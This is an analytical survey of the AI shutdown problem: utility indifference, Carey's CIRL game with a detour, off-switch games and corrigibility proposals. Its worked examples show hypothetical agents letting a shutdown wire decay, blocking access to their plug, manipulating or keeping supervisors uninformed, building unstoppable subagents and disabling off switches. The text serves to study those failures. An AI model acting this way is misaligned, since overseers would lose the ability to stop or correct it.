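Laurent Orseau and Armstrong later studied learning agents that people can interrupt without teaching them to avoid interruption, but those agents cannot modify themselves. Arbital's article explains why some standard learning methods have this property. Q-learning, for example, values each situation by the best situation the agent could reach from it, so forced inaction doesn't lower the value of the situations where it happens. According to the article, an artificial general intelligence is unlikely to be blind to interruption in this way. Orseau and Armstrong's result therefore does not answer Yudkowsky and Fallenstein's argument, which concerns agents that understand and can change their own code.

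### What Armstrong expected in 2010

Armstrong's original report on utility indifference was more hopeful about self-improvement. It treats the correction as a filter that the designers apply to the agent's utility function. Applying the filter a second time changes nothing, and any utility function that the filter leaves unchanged is indifferent to the event in question. Armstrong thought it "feels evident" that an agent with such a utility function would replace it only with another of the same kind, unless the filter put it at a disadvantage, for example because another agent had sworn to blow up AIs with indifferent utility functions. He also thought the agent would find it hard to drop the filter and fool its makers if the filter sat in one place in the code and was easy to verify.

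Armstrong warned that this expectation is not automatically true. For instance, the agent might raise the utility of defecting in worlds where the event never happens. It would still be formally indifferent, but this would defeat the purpose of making it so. He concluded that designers must take great care to maintain indifference in a self-improving AI.

A successor that ignores the shutdown button and keeps maximising U_N gets the same U_N whether or not anyone presses the button, so it is as indifferent to a press as the agent that built it. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein's argument therefore does not show that indifference will disappear. Such a successor could satisfy Armstrong's expectation and still be impossible to stop. Checking that the filter survives each rewrite would not reveal that it cannot be stopped.

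The difference matters less in Armstrong's scenario, where explosives stop the machine regardless of its code. In the 2015 model, the agent shuts itself down, so the shutdown depends on code that the agent is free to discard. But even in Armstrong's scenario, destroying the machine would not stop any subagents it had built elsewhere.

### Carey's game with a detour

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests a simple form of indifference on a machine that doesn't know exactly what a person wants and learns it from the person's instructions. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework for such machines. In Carey's game, the machine chooses between a safe course, which is worth 1 to the person, and a risky one, which is worth 2 in half of all games and −50 in the other half. Only the person knows which kind of game it is.

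One machine in ten also has a sign error in its reward function, which assigns +54 to the bad outcome instead of −50. A faulty machine always takes the risky course, because its expected reward from doing so is at least 2 whatever the person says. As a result, the person loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Even if the person got the maximum of 2 in all the other games, the average would be 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6.

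A shutdown button can improve the outcome of the game. The machine passes through a "button state" on its way to the risky course, and its programmers have hard-coded it to obey a shutdown instruction there. The person always orders the safe course and shuts the machine down if it heads for the risky one. Sound machines follow the order and earn 1, while faulty machines are shut down and earn 0, so the average is 0.9.

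Carey then adds a detour that leads to the risky course without passing through the button state. If the reward for shutting down is 0, a faulty machine takes the detour to avoid the button state, where a person may press the button. If the reward is 100, both the faulty machine and the sound one let the person shut them down, and the game is worth nothing to the person.

Utility indifference sets the reward for shutting down between these extremes. Carey makes it equal to what the machine, once in the button state, would expect to get by carrying on. The outcome then depends on whether the detour slightly raises or lowers the machine's reward. In one game in the 2018 conference version of the paper, the detour lowers it by 0.01, so the faulty machine goes to the button state and lets the person shut it down, and the average is 0.9 again. In the other game, the detour raises it by 0.01, so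 the faulty machine takes the detour, and the person loses on average whatever instructions they give. Carey considers a small gain just as realistic as a small loss, since the machine might find another use for the button's physical or computational resources.

The faulty machine gains 0.01, which corresponds to ε in Theorem 6, and the person loses 50 in half the games where this happens. In the 2015 model, the harm from a missed shutdown is a score that the designers put into U_S. Here the person is harmed directly, because the machine's ordinary reward function has exactly the kind of error that a shutdown button is meant to guard against. The game also shows that hard-coded obedience is not enough, because the faulty machine avoids the only state in which the obedience code has any effect, without ever disobeying a shutdown instruction or editing that code. Carey points out that the detour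 can equally represent a machine removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown, in which case the game shows the same failure with subagents.

Carey calls this a "very naive" reading of utility indifference, but the 2015 correction term would rank the two routes the same way, since it too makes the route through the button state worth what the machine expects if no press comes. Carey also considers a more exact reward, equal to what the machine would get by avoiding shutdown altogether, including the extra 0.01. The two routes then tie, and the theory often does not determine which one the machine takes. If a rule made the machine defer to the person in every tie, it would defer whenever it could affect the chance of a shutdown, because it would be indifferent in all those situations. It would then lose the autonomy that made it useful. Carey leaves the problem unresolved.

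The 2017 version ends with a call for a small shutdown module whose code people can rigorously verify. The module should be able to override the machine's other actions, and the machine should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it and "some small incentive" to keep it. In the game with the detour, an incentive of 0.01 was enough to bring the faulty machine to the button state, but only because nothing on the other route was worth more.

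In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt later worked out conditions under which utility indifference does make an agent shut down on request. They use a simple U_S that subtracts a fixed penalty, k, if shutdown has not happened, and prove that some value of k works. Their proof assumes that, whatever the agent did at its first decision, it can still obey at its second and can stop its subagents. The construction agent breaks this assumption when it writes the quick software. Carey and Everitt note that indifferent agents in general do not prepare for a shutdown instruction and may therefore build incorrigible subagents, and they give an example in an appendix. Even when all the conditions hold, the proof establishes only the weaker form of obedience, in which the agent stops if somebody asks. A larger k can give the agent a stronger incentive to obey at the second decision, but it does not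 affect whether the agent will be able to stop its machines by then.

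## Broken buttons, cut wires and uninformed overseers

A construction agent that writes software without a shutdown routine damages its ability to respond to a shutdown command, and the correction term f compensates it for that damage. A broken wire only makes a button press less likely to reach the agent, so f has nothing to compensate for. The agent neglects the wire because, by Theorem 4, the probability of a press doesn't affect an action's value.

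Armstrong and O'Rourke list "effective disbelief" among the goals of indifference methods, meaning that an agent behaves as if some event could never happen. An agent that plans as if the shutdown button will never be pressed has no use for the equipment that would report a press. But in Arbital's description of the problem that utility indifference is supposed to solve, the AI should also want to preserve the button and its own readiness to respond to it.

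### A corroded wire

The warehouse robot moves 10 pallets on a day without a press, and its supervisor presses the button on one day in five, for reasons unrelated to pallets. An intact wire carries every press, but the corroded wire carries only one in ten, so with that wire a press reaches the robot on 2 per cent of days. Even with the wire cut, stray current trips the receiver on one day in a thousand. If a press has no effect, the supervisor does not try again.

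The robot would lose 0.1 of a pallet by mending the wire or by going out of its way to cut it. A shortcut through the cable duct would gain it 0.1 of a pallet and sever the wire. The last two columns show the value of each choice to a robot with the simple joined function, which has no correction term, when shutting down after a press has a utility of 2 or 20.

| First action | v_N | Chance that a press arrives | Worth to the indifferent robot | Joined function, shutdown pays 2 | Joined function, shutdown pays 20 |
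|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the wire corroded | 10 | 2% | 10 | 9.84 | 10.20 |
| Mend it | 9.9 | 20% | 9.9 | 8.32 | 11.92 |
| Cut it on purpose | 9.9 | 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.89 | 9.91 |
| Take the shortcut that cuts it | 10.1 | 0.1% | 10.1 | 10.09 | 10.11 |

The indifferent robot won't give up 0.1 utility to cut the wire, as Armstrong's method intended, but it also won't give up 0.1 to mend it, and it takes the shortcut. Because wires corrode on their own and do not mend themselves, a robot that is indifferent to the chance of a press will tend to let that chance fall.

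When shutdown is worth 20, the joined function makes the robot mend the wire and even pass up the shortcut. But it mends the wire because it prefers to be switched off, which is also why it would frighten the staff. When shutdown is worth 2, it deliberately cuts the wire. With the construction software, by contrast, the joined function gave the agent a reason to write a shutdown routine because runaway cranes scored worse than a safe halt. The wire in the 2015 model has no such separate value. It only changes the chance of a press, so any rule that makes that chance worthless also makes the wire worthless.

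If the repair takes no time away from the robot's work, perhaps because the robot can do it while its battery charges, mending the wire and leaving it alone are both worth 10. The outcome then depends on how the program breaks ties. It might take the first option on its list or pick one at random. Cutting the wire also ties if it takes no time away from the work, so a robot with an arbitrary tie-breaking rule might cut it for no reason. Designers could add a rule that favours repair whenever two options tie, without lowering U_N. But the rule would stop applying as soon as the repair took one second of working time, and rounding errors in the robot's estimates could break the tie even without that extra second.

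According to Carey and Everitt, a utility-indifferent agent need not have any incentive to preserve shutdown apparatus "that is only used during shutdown". Designers can protect some of the signal path by making the agent's ordinary work depend on it. If the stop signal travels over the same radio link that brings a robot its orders, the robot will repair the link to keep receiving orders. This approach protects only the parts that the work needs. The robot would still give up the channel reserved for the stop signal if that sped up its orders a little, and it would have no reason to maintain the button at the far end.

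### The push and the signal

Whether the robot neglects the wire can depend on what counts as a press. Soares and colleagues define Press as a set of observations, so the robot switches to U_S when the signal arrives. Carey and Everitt define their version of utility indifference in terms of the human's request, so U_S applies as soon as the supervisor pushes the button, even if the robot never finds out.

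With a dead wire, a robot built on requests hears nothing and can't tell whether anyone has pushed the button. Carey and Everitt note that at its second decision such an agent maximises a mixture of its two utility functions, weighted by how likely it thinks a request is. Suppose that halting scores 0 under both functions and that running on after a request scores −k. The robot puts the chance of a push at 20 per cent, so carrying on is worth

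0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × k

If k is 20, this comes to 4 and the robot carries on. If k is 1,000, it comes to −192 and the robot halts because somebody may have pushed the button.

The robot can foresee this when it decides whether to mend the wire. When k is 1,000, it would stand idle all day with a dead wire, so v_N is 0. With an intact wire, silence means that nobody has pushed the button, so the robot can work and v_N is 9.9. It therefore mends the wire. When k is 20, it would work through the silence anyway, so it leaves the wire dead and gets 10. The decision changes at k = 40.

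Harsher penalties did not help with the construction agent because it could not stop its machines, however much it wanted to. The robot with a dead wire can stop at any moment but doesn't know when it should. With a high k, that ignorance makes the robot lose pallets, and the correction term does not compensate for the loss.

Mending the wire is only one way for the robot to reduce its uncertainty about whether the button has been pushed. It might point a camera at the button, which would be harmless. It might also give up 0.05 of a pallet to lock the control room, so that someone manages to push the button on only one day in a thousand. Continuing to work when no signal arrives is then worth about 0.999 × 9.95 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.94, so the robot works. Its v_N is 9.95, which is higher than if it mends the wire. Each action is still worth exactly its v_N, as Theorem 4 requires, but v_N now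 depends on how likely a push is, because that affects what the robot does when it is unsure. Counting the push instead of the signal gives the robot a reason to maintain the wire, and can also give it a reason to keep people away from the button.

Under the 2015 definition, neither incentive arises. A robot that can see its supervisor pressing a dead button will keep stacking pallets unless its designers included that sight in Press. They could include it, along with shouted orders and text messages, and each addition would give the supervisor another way to shut the robot down. But the robot would have no more reason to keep these channels working than it had to maintain the wire.

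The online post *Stop button* proposes a utility function that starts a step earlier, with what people want. A human's wish to press the button should lead to a press, and the press should lead to a shutdown. A dead wire would break the link between press and shutdown, so it would count against the agent even on days when the agent received no signal. However, the agent would need a model of what its overseers want.

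### When a press becomes impossible

The stray current in the example keeps the chance of a press above zero even when the wire is cut. Without the current, cutting the wire would make a press impossible, and the proof of Theorem 4 does not cover that case. Both v_S and f would be undefined, and the expected utility of cutting the wire would include the term zero times f.

By the usual convention, impossible cases contribute nothing, so the action is still worth v_N. This agrees with the cases where a press is possible but unlikely, where the action is worth exactly v_N whether the chance of a press is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Under this convention, the robot neglects a dead wire just as it neglects a corroded one.

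A programmer might instead have the robot reject any action whose worth it can't compute. The robot would then refuse a shortcut that severed the wire completely, but accept one that left a one-in-a-billion chance of a signal getting through. If the wire were already dead, every option except repair would be uncomputable, so the robot would repair it. A designer might welcome that behavior, but it would come from an error check, and a single stray signal a year would make the other options computable and remove the robot's reason to repair the wire.

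Armstrong's warning about dividing zero by zero concerns the opposite fault. His correction uses the average utility of worlds in which the explosives do not go off, so it fails if the machine becomes certain that they will. The warehouse robot's equivalent is a button jammed in the "on" position. No convention helps here, because the undefined term is v_N, which is all that an action is worth to an indifferent agent, whereas the term that a dead button leaves undefined has no weight.

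Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement, which addresses this because nothing the machine learns or does beforehand should change the odds of the result. But a cable still has to connect the measurement to the explosives. If that cable rots, the machine's expected utility stays the same, because the correction already gave it the same average in both cases. It has no more reason to report the rotten cable than the robot has to report its wire.

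Carey and Everitt deal with the gap by assumption. They require every instruction to have a nonzero probability under each policy the agent could follow, including locking the operator out or winning the operator over completely. They therefore assume that no available policy can make a request impossible. The condition concerns only whether the request is made, so a severed wire does not violate it. The assumption is weak because a chance of one in a billion satisfies it, and for the same reason it gives the operator little protection in practice.

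### Pulling the plug

A dead button matters even if the supervisor can walk over and pull the plug, because the correction term compensates the robot only for a press. In the 2015 model, a press is something the agent observes, and a robot without power observes nothing, so unplugging it does not count as a press. If the robot expects to lose a day's pallets by being unplugged, the correction term does not compensate it for that loss.

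Suppose the wire is dead and the supervisor no longer gives up when the button fails. On one day in five she wants the robot off, pushes the button, sees no effect and pulls the plug before the robot has moved anything. The robot's v_N is now 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it sacrifices 0.1 of a pallet to bolt a cover over the socket, v_N rises to 9.9. The indifferent robot will therefore block access to its plug, although it would sacrifice nothing to interfere with its button.

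Mending the wire also gives 9.9. On days when the supervisor wants the robot off, the push then gets through, so she leaves the plug alone, and those days drop out of v_N, which counts only days without a press. The plug therefore gives the robot a reason to repair its button, which it didn't have when she gave up after a failed push. The robot chooses whichever option lowers its payoff less, so if a cover lowers it by 0.05 and a repair by 0.1, it fits the cover.

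The robot has less reason to guard the socket as the button becomes more reliable. If the wire carries 99 pushes in 100, the supervisor has to pull the plug on 0.2 per cent of days. That lowers v_N from 10 to about 9.975, so the robot would give up at most 0.025 of a pallet to guard the socket, and nothing if the wire were perfect.

In another version of indifference, a perfect wire does not help. Jessica Taylor describes it in a 2016 post, *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the problem involving backup methods of shutdown. An imaginary three-sided die determines what happens to the button. On one very unlikely result, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down, and on another, equally unlikely, a hidden mechanism pushes it. On the third, the button works normally. The agent gives weight only to the two unlikely results,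 and putting nearly all of that weight on the first produces a variant of utility indifference.

Such an agent has no reason to push or block the button, because physical force on the button makes no difference in the worlds it cares about. But people in those worlds may still try to push it, and when it fails, they turn to other means, such as bombs in Taylor's example. Bombs would reduce the agent's normal utility, so it prefers a policy that stops people from using them, for instance by psychological manipulation. Taylor considers telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but calls this solution "brittle and unrealistic".

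The agents differ in what they infer from an unpressed button. The warehouse robot conditions on receiving no press, so if its wire works, it can take the lack of a press as a sign that its supervisor is content. The agent in Taylor's version imagines the button held up by a mechanism unrelated to what people want, so its beliefs about their intentions don't change. If there is a 20 per cent chance that people want it off and would succeed in shutting it down without the button, it faces the same loss as the robot with the dead wire, even if its real button has never failed.

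Designers could try to extend the correction to cover pulling the plug. In Carey and Everitt's model, a human's request can shut the agent down directly, as pulling the plug does, so a correction based on requests would cover both routes. It would not cover a power cut, which nobody requests. The robot would still guard against power cuts, as any agent that wants to move pallets would, and a spare battery that keeps it running through a power cut also keeps it running after somebody pulls the plug. The correction would give it no reason to choose a battery that the supervisor could disconnect.

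### An operator who does not ask

The signal path begins with a person deciding that the agent should stop. In Carey and Everitt's example of a manipulated operator, an obedient AI system disrupts this step. The system first decides whether to manipulate the operator, then whether to shut down. An operator who is not manipulated requests shutdown exactly when they want it. The system's normal reward favours staying on and adds a bonus, γ, for manipulating, while its shutdown reward favours being off.

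A utility-indifferent system first chooses the action that would earn the most normal reward if no shutdown request came. Manipulating adds γ to that reward, so the system manipulates, however small γ is. At its second decision it does what the operator asked. If the operator wanted it off but the manipulation worked, it receives no request and keeps running. The operator loses 4 in those cases, which helps bring their average payoff down to −1/4.

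The system gains nothing from the missing requests. Theorem 4 implies that it would leave the operator alone if γ were negative. As with the shortcut through the cable duct, the agent manipulates the operator for a small reward of some other kind, and the loss of control is a side effect. For example, a chatbot may learn that flattery makes conversations go more smoothly, and flattered users may be slower to notice that they would rather stop. A robot may stack damaged pallets behind sound ones because that is quicker, which also hides the damage from its supervisor.

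Carey and Everitt's proof about utility indifference excludes such cases with a "bridging assumption", which requires that whatever serves the normal task best, if no shutdown request comes, also keeps the human vigilant. The correction term does not make this true. They suggest that indifference methods could discourage lying, which seems right for lies meant only to prevent a request. But the robot still has an incentive to tell a lie that also saves time, or to stay silent about a problem if telling the supervisor would take a second it could spend on pallets. Carey and Everitt also mention having AI advisers debate a plan's merits and training an agent to describe the consequences of its plans to people. Either method would have to supply information that indifference gives the agent no reason to volunteer.

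The robot's neutrality also depends on the supervisor pushing the button for reasons unrelated to pallets, as the wire example assumed. Theorem 4 makes the agent indifferent to the probability of a press, but v_N still depends on which days the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 under U_N if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Suppose a small mechanical arm will press the shutdown button on heads. The button then stays unpressed only on tails, so v_N is 0. Without the arm, v_N would be 5, so the agent has an incentive to remove the arm.

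A well-informed supervisor can act like that arm. Suppose the robot moves an average of 10 pallets a day, but on one day in five somebody leaves a fire door open, and the robot can move 20 by driving through it and blocking the exit. If the supervisor knows, she stops the robot on those days, and v_N is the average over the remaining days, which is 10. If she doesn't know, v_N is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. The robot would give up almost two pallets a day to keep her from finding out, or to cut her wire. Designers want a shutdown button for days like these, when the untrusted U_N gives a high score to something that people would stop.

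Soares and colleagues describe the general case, in which an agent that expects people to shut it down after what it regards as very good news has an incentive to change those people so that they don't. Shutdown after bad news has the opposite effect. If the supervisor switches the robot off on days when it has broken down anyway, a working wire removes those days from v_N, and the robot will accept some loss to keep the wire working. Soares and colleagues think that counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news this way, but leave the investigation to later work.

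## Whether the failure can be avoided without changing normal behaviour

Counterfactual reasoning might stop an agent from arranging presses to suit itself, but it would not make the agent mend a wire or write a shutdown routine. That neglect follows from an argument in which the correction term plays no part:

1. Until it observes a press, the agent chooses exactly as a U_N maximiser would.
2. U_N gives no value to a working shutdown mechanism.
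3. Upkeep of the mechanism costs some U_N.

Therefore the agent does no upkeep.

For any plan that includes upkeep of the shutdown mechanism, another plan omits the upkeep and yields slightly more U_N. A U_N maximiser therefore prefers the plan without upkeep, as does any agent that makes the same choices. Theorem 6 is this argument applied to the 2015 formula.

The argument is valid, so a design in which the agent maintains its shutdown mechanism must make at least one premise false. The argument does not prove that useful agents always neglect the mechanism, since an agent can be useful without always choosing as a U_N maximiser would. It also does not prove that the agent will attack the mechanism, unless doing so happens to increase U_N.

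### Two demands that pull against each other

Two of the five demands on U conflict here. One requires the agent to build only machines that also shut down when the button is pressed, which usually means giving up some U_N. The other requires it to maximise U_N in all other respects, which rules out that sacrifice. Soares and colleagues say the agent must neglect the shutdown mechanism if it is to behave exactly as a U_N maximiser before the button is pressed, since a true U_N maximiser would take the quick software however low its value under U_S. They suspect that no simple combination of U_N and U_S of the form they studied can meet all their demands, and suggest that a solution may have to abandon utility maximisation.

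A more complicated utility function would not avoid the failure. The demand that the agent act like a U_N maximiser needs an exact reading, because a U_N maximiser that expects a press and wants pallets whether or not the button is pressed has reason to block the button. The 2015 model therefore uses a U_N maximiser that believes no press will come. That reading and the demand to shut down after a press settle every choice in the three-step model except ties, so any utility function that satisfies both produces the same behaviour as the indifferent agent, including the neglect of the shutdown mechanism. Designers who want different behaviour have to change what it means to act like a U_N maximiser.

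Changing how the agent interprets an unpressed button does seem to help with the incentive to arrange a press after bad news. In the coin-toss example, where only heads is worth anything to the agent, suppose it can build an arm that presses the button on tails. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so v_N rises from 5 to 10. The agent wants the arm because it treats an unpressed button as evidence about the coin. If it instead imagined something outside its control holding the button up, the coin would land heads half the time with or without the arm, so the arm would be worth nothing to it.

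The same change does not help in the construction software case. Whether the agent learns that the button won't be pressed or imagines that something prevents the press, the quick software yields 100 and the careful software 99.9. The agent has not made a mistake about evidence, so there is no such mistake for a better theory of reasoning to correct.

### Indifference or sensible bets

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, an online post, arrives at a broader conflict by looking at preferences instead of formulas. It sets out two conditions on an agent that should be indifferent to some event, such as a press, while pursuing a utility function:

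- **Weak indifference:** if one action has a higher expected utility than another given a press, and also given no press, the agent prefers it.
- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions leave the chance of a press the same, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

An agent that violates weak indifference is in effect willing to give something up to change the chance of a press. The post therefore links weak indifference to the demands that the agent neither prevent nor cause a press. It links sane pure bets to the demand that the agent maximise U_N when there is no press.

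The proof uses a story about a war between Northland and Southland. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier argues so well for peace that the country he visits will probably surrender, and he charges a small fee for carrying a bet against his hosts.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
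|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

An agent that satisfies both sane pure bets and weak indifference has circular preferences. If it starts by sending the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland, then by sane pure bets it prefers to bet on Southland instead. Sending him to Southland with that same bet pays 0.1 more whoever wins, so by weak indifference it prefers that. With the courier going to Southland, it prefers by sane pure bets to switch the bet to Northland, and then by weak indifference to send that bet to Northland, which is where it started. The construction works for any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes.

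That includes the simple joined function. Writing software is a pure bet, since neither version changes the chance of a press, so an agent that makes sane pure bets with the joined function writes the careful software. But the proof shows that, unless its preferences are circular, the same agent will in some situations pass over an option that is better whether or not the button is pressed. The indifferent agent instead fails to make sane pure bets. According to the post, it would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is likely.

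It isn't clear that designers should want sane pure bets. A commenter on the post imagines a machine that develops medicine to raise human intelligence. It could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence and also makes people love the machine and never want to shut it down. The chance that anyone presses the shutdown button is about zero either way. Since the virus brings the benefits sooner, a machine that makes sane pure bets releases it. Requiring the machine to maximise U_N exactly means requiring it to follow a function that the designers distrust, and exact maximisation does harm in the cases where they distrust it most.

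In a Markov decision process, an agent moves step by step between states. In the discussion under *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?*, one participant reports having proved that, in one particular process of this kind, corrigibility is incompatible with maximising expected utility except in trivial cases. Whether this holds for all such processes remains open.

### Caring a little about every future goal

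In *Corrigibility thoughts I*, a post about agents whose operators may replace their goal, Armstrong argues against the premise that the agent should act as a pure U_N maximiser. His agent maximises paperclips, but its operators will almost certainly change it into a staple maximiser. The agent can invest in a paperclip company or a staple company.

He first argues that there is no clear line between building a subagent and taking any other action. Buying shares that the agent can never sell amounts to handing the money to a subagent that only ever wants paperclips. Keeping the right to sell amounts to using a subagent that the operators can redirect. The demand for corrigible subagents is therefore really about which options the agent keeps open. He then compares four investments. B and D let the agent choose between two outcomes later, so the table gives the better one for whichever goal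 it then has:

| Option | Can the agent still choose later? | Paperclip utility if its goal stays the same | Staple utility if its goal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 100 | 0 |
| B | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| C | No | 101 | −1,000,000 |
| D | Yes | 101 | −999,000 |

Under option C, the agent buys slightly more of the paperclip company but destroys the staple company and most of the rest of the world. An agent that cares only about paperclips until its goal changes chooses C or D over B, even though the operators are almost sure to change the goal. A general preference for flexibility doesn't prevent the disaster, because D leaves the widest range of outcomes open. The later choice changes staple utility by 1,000 under D but by only 100 under B. Armstrong concludes that the agent must care at least a little about every utility function it might later receive, unless we accept that giving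 it extra options can make the expected result worse.

If the agent in this example gives staples a weight of *w* and paperclips the rest, B is worth 100 whichever goal it ends up with, and C is worth 101 × (1 − *w*) − 1,000,000 × *w*. The agent therefore prefers B once *w* exceeds about one in a million. For the construction software, the threshold is about one in 10,000. The weight an agent needs is roughly what it loses by doing the upkeep divided by the damage the upkeep prevents, so no single tiny weight protects every part of a shutdown mechanism.

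Armstrong warns that the boundaries of his model are very unclear. His conclusion also depends on the assumption about extra options, which someone who insists on exact U_N maximisation can reject. They would then have to accept that an agent with more options may do worse on the goal it is about to receive, and they would have to keep options like C out of its reach.

With a shutdown button, the agent has to care about only one later goal, U_S. If operators can install any goal they like, it has to care about every goal they might choose, and nobody can list those in advance. In either case it stops being a pure U_N maximiser and will sometimes give up paperclips for a goal it doesn't yet have.

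### Writing upkeep into the normal goal

Designers could change U_N itself and still have the agent maximise it exactly. If U_N subtracts 5 for software that ignores the button, the quick software yields 95 instead of 100, so the agent writes the careful software, which yields 99.9. This penalty is part of v_N, which the correction term leaves unchanged. The term did cancel the penalty of 1,000 in U_S.

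*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes this approach for agents that build other agents. It starts with a reward function that penalises building any agent that is not recursively corrigible, meaning corrigible itself and disposed to build only agents of the same kind. With the penalty alone, the agent would still have a reason to avoid building machines that other people can update, since an update might turn them against its goal. The transformation therefore lets the agent reject updates to itself and to every agent it creates. It values each action at the reward the agent could expect after rejecting updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The agent no longer has that reason to avoid building updatable machines, because each action is valued as if updates will be rejected, and the bonus leads it to accept them anyway.

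The resulting agent is recursively corrigible and suffers no performance penalty when nobody requests an update (Theorem 3.6 of the paper). This is consistent with the three-premise argument because the theorem measures performance against the penalised reward function, not the designers' original one. In the construction example, the agent would perform perfectly by the new U_N, but the building would still lose 0.1 by the old one.

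The penalty also needs a definition of what it penalises. Soares and colleagues distrust a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons, as they do a penalty for lying, because the agent has a motive to get round the definition. That motive is weaker in an indifferent agent, which would save only 0.1 by doing so. It would still prefer software that met the definition on paper and took less work to write.

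### An agent unsure of its own goal

A commenter on Armstrong's post reads "caring a bit" about a goal as a small probability of caring about it a lot. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds on a similar uncertainty. Its robot tries to do what is good for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, bypassing the human (for instance by disabling its off switch), switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the plan or presses the switch. Being off has a value of 0.

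Suppose the robot's plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the human, who knows which. Acting at once and switching off are each worth 0 on average. Waiting for her decision is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because she stops the plan whenever it is bad. If the robot's switch were broken and it had no other way to learn her opinion, it would accept a loss of up to 5 to have the switch repaired.

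The premise that U_N gives no value to a working mechanism is therefore false here. The robot maximises its normal utility throughout, and a press gives it information about that utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a lightning strike, which also stops a robot but gives no information about whether its plan was good. When they model the human as such a chance event, waiting is never better than the best of the other two choices, and they compare this result to the indifference of the 2015 paper.

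The gain from waiting for a rational human is

Δ = the smaller of P(U > 0) × E(U | U > 0) and P(U < 0) × E(−U | U < 0)

where U is the plan's worth to her. A robot that would otherwise have acted avoids the losses from bad plans, and one that would otherwise have switched itself off collects the gains from good plans. By their Theorem 1, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the plan could be either good or bad.

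This kind of uncertainty also gives an agent a reason to preserve its stopping response. Suppose the construction agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its overseers will discover that the work is harmful and press the button, and that cranes which kept running would then do 1,000 units of damage by the standard it is trying to serve. Careful software prevents an expected loss of 10 units at a loss of 0.1, and no correction term compensates the agent for the 10 if it leaves the software out.

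### How the incentive runs out

The robot has less reason to preserve its switch as it becomes more confident in its plan. The last column of this table gives the value of a working switch when the supervisor makes the wrong call one time in 20, whether the plan is good or bad.

| Chance that the plan is good | Acting without asking | Asking a supervisor who is always right | Value of a working switch | Value if she is wrong 1 time in 20 |
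|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.5 |

If upkeep lowers the robot's utility by 0.1 a day and the robot makes one such decision a day, it stops mending the switch once it is more than 99 per cent sure of each day's plan, even with a perfect supervisor. A robot that learns well from people will become surer of its plans and so move down the table.

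With a fallible supervisor the value can turn negative, and the robot would then pay to disable the switch. In this example that happens when she is more likely to be wrong than the plan is to be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that ignoring the human is sometimes right. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They also analyse a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the plan follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²,

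Δ = σ² × E(slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the plan as the plan gets better. A correction is a case where she overrides what the robot would have done. The robot therefore defers when it is unsure and her decisions track the plan's quality, and it stops deferring when it has a strong opinion that she often overrules.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different model. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if there is uncertainty. The paper assumes that both sides know the robot's starting beliefs, and says this is unlikely outside the model.

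Even a careful supervisor can be wrong because she sees less than the robot does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases where each side sees only part of the situation, and finds that this gives the machine new incentives to disable its switch. A warehouse robot might know that a cracked floor was repaired last night and is now safe, while the supervisor, who doesn't know about the repair, would stop it from crossing. The robot serves her interests better by crossing without asking her. Telling her about the repair would remove the disagreement, but only if she believed the robot.

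Extra uncertainty about the goal strengthens a robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, so designers cannot fix the failure by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate robots that receive a noisy signal of what their customer wants, and find that the robots produce the most value when their uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. The loss from extra uncertainty is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. The researchers also note that, in their model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

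### Wrong about what to be unsure of

Uncertainty helps only if it covers the actual mistake. Soares and colleagues give the example of a machine built to maximise everybody's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it that they are unhappy. The machine would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it is not uncertain about the rule that defines satisfaction.

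The sign error in Carey's game has the same effect. The faulty machine expects the risky course to be worth either 2 or 54. Neither is negative, so the second term in the formula for Δ vanishes and the switch is worth nothing to the machine. Carey argues that a wrong prior could cause the same trouble as a wrong reward function. The reassuring theorems assume that the machine ends up with correct beliefs about what people want, but a machine that rules out the truth at the start will never reach them. To be corrigible, it would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and values is computationally intractable. Designers would have to rely on approximations and get those right too. Carey points out that a shutdown button exists for the case where the other safeguards have failed.

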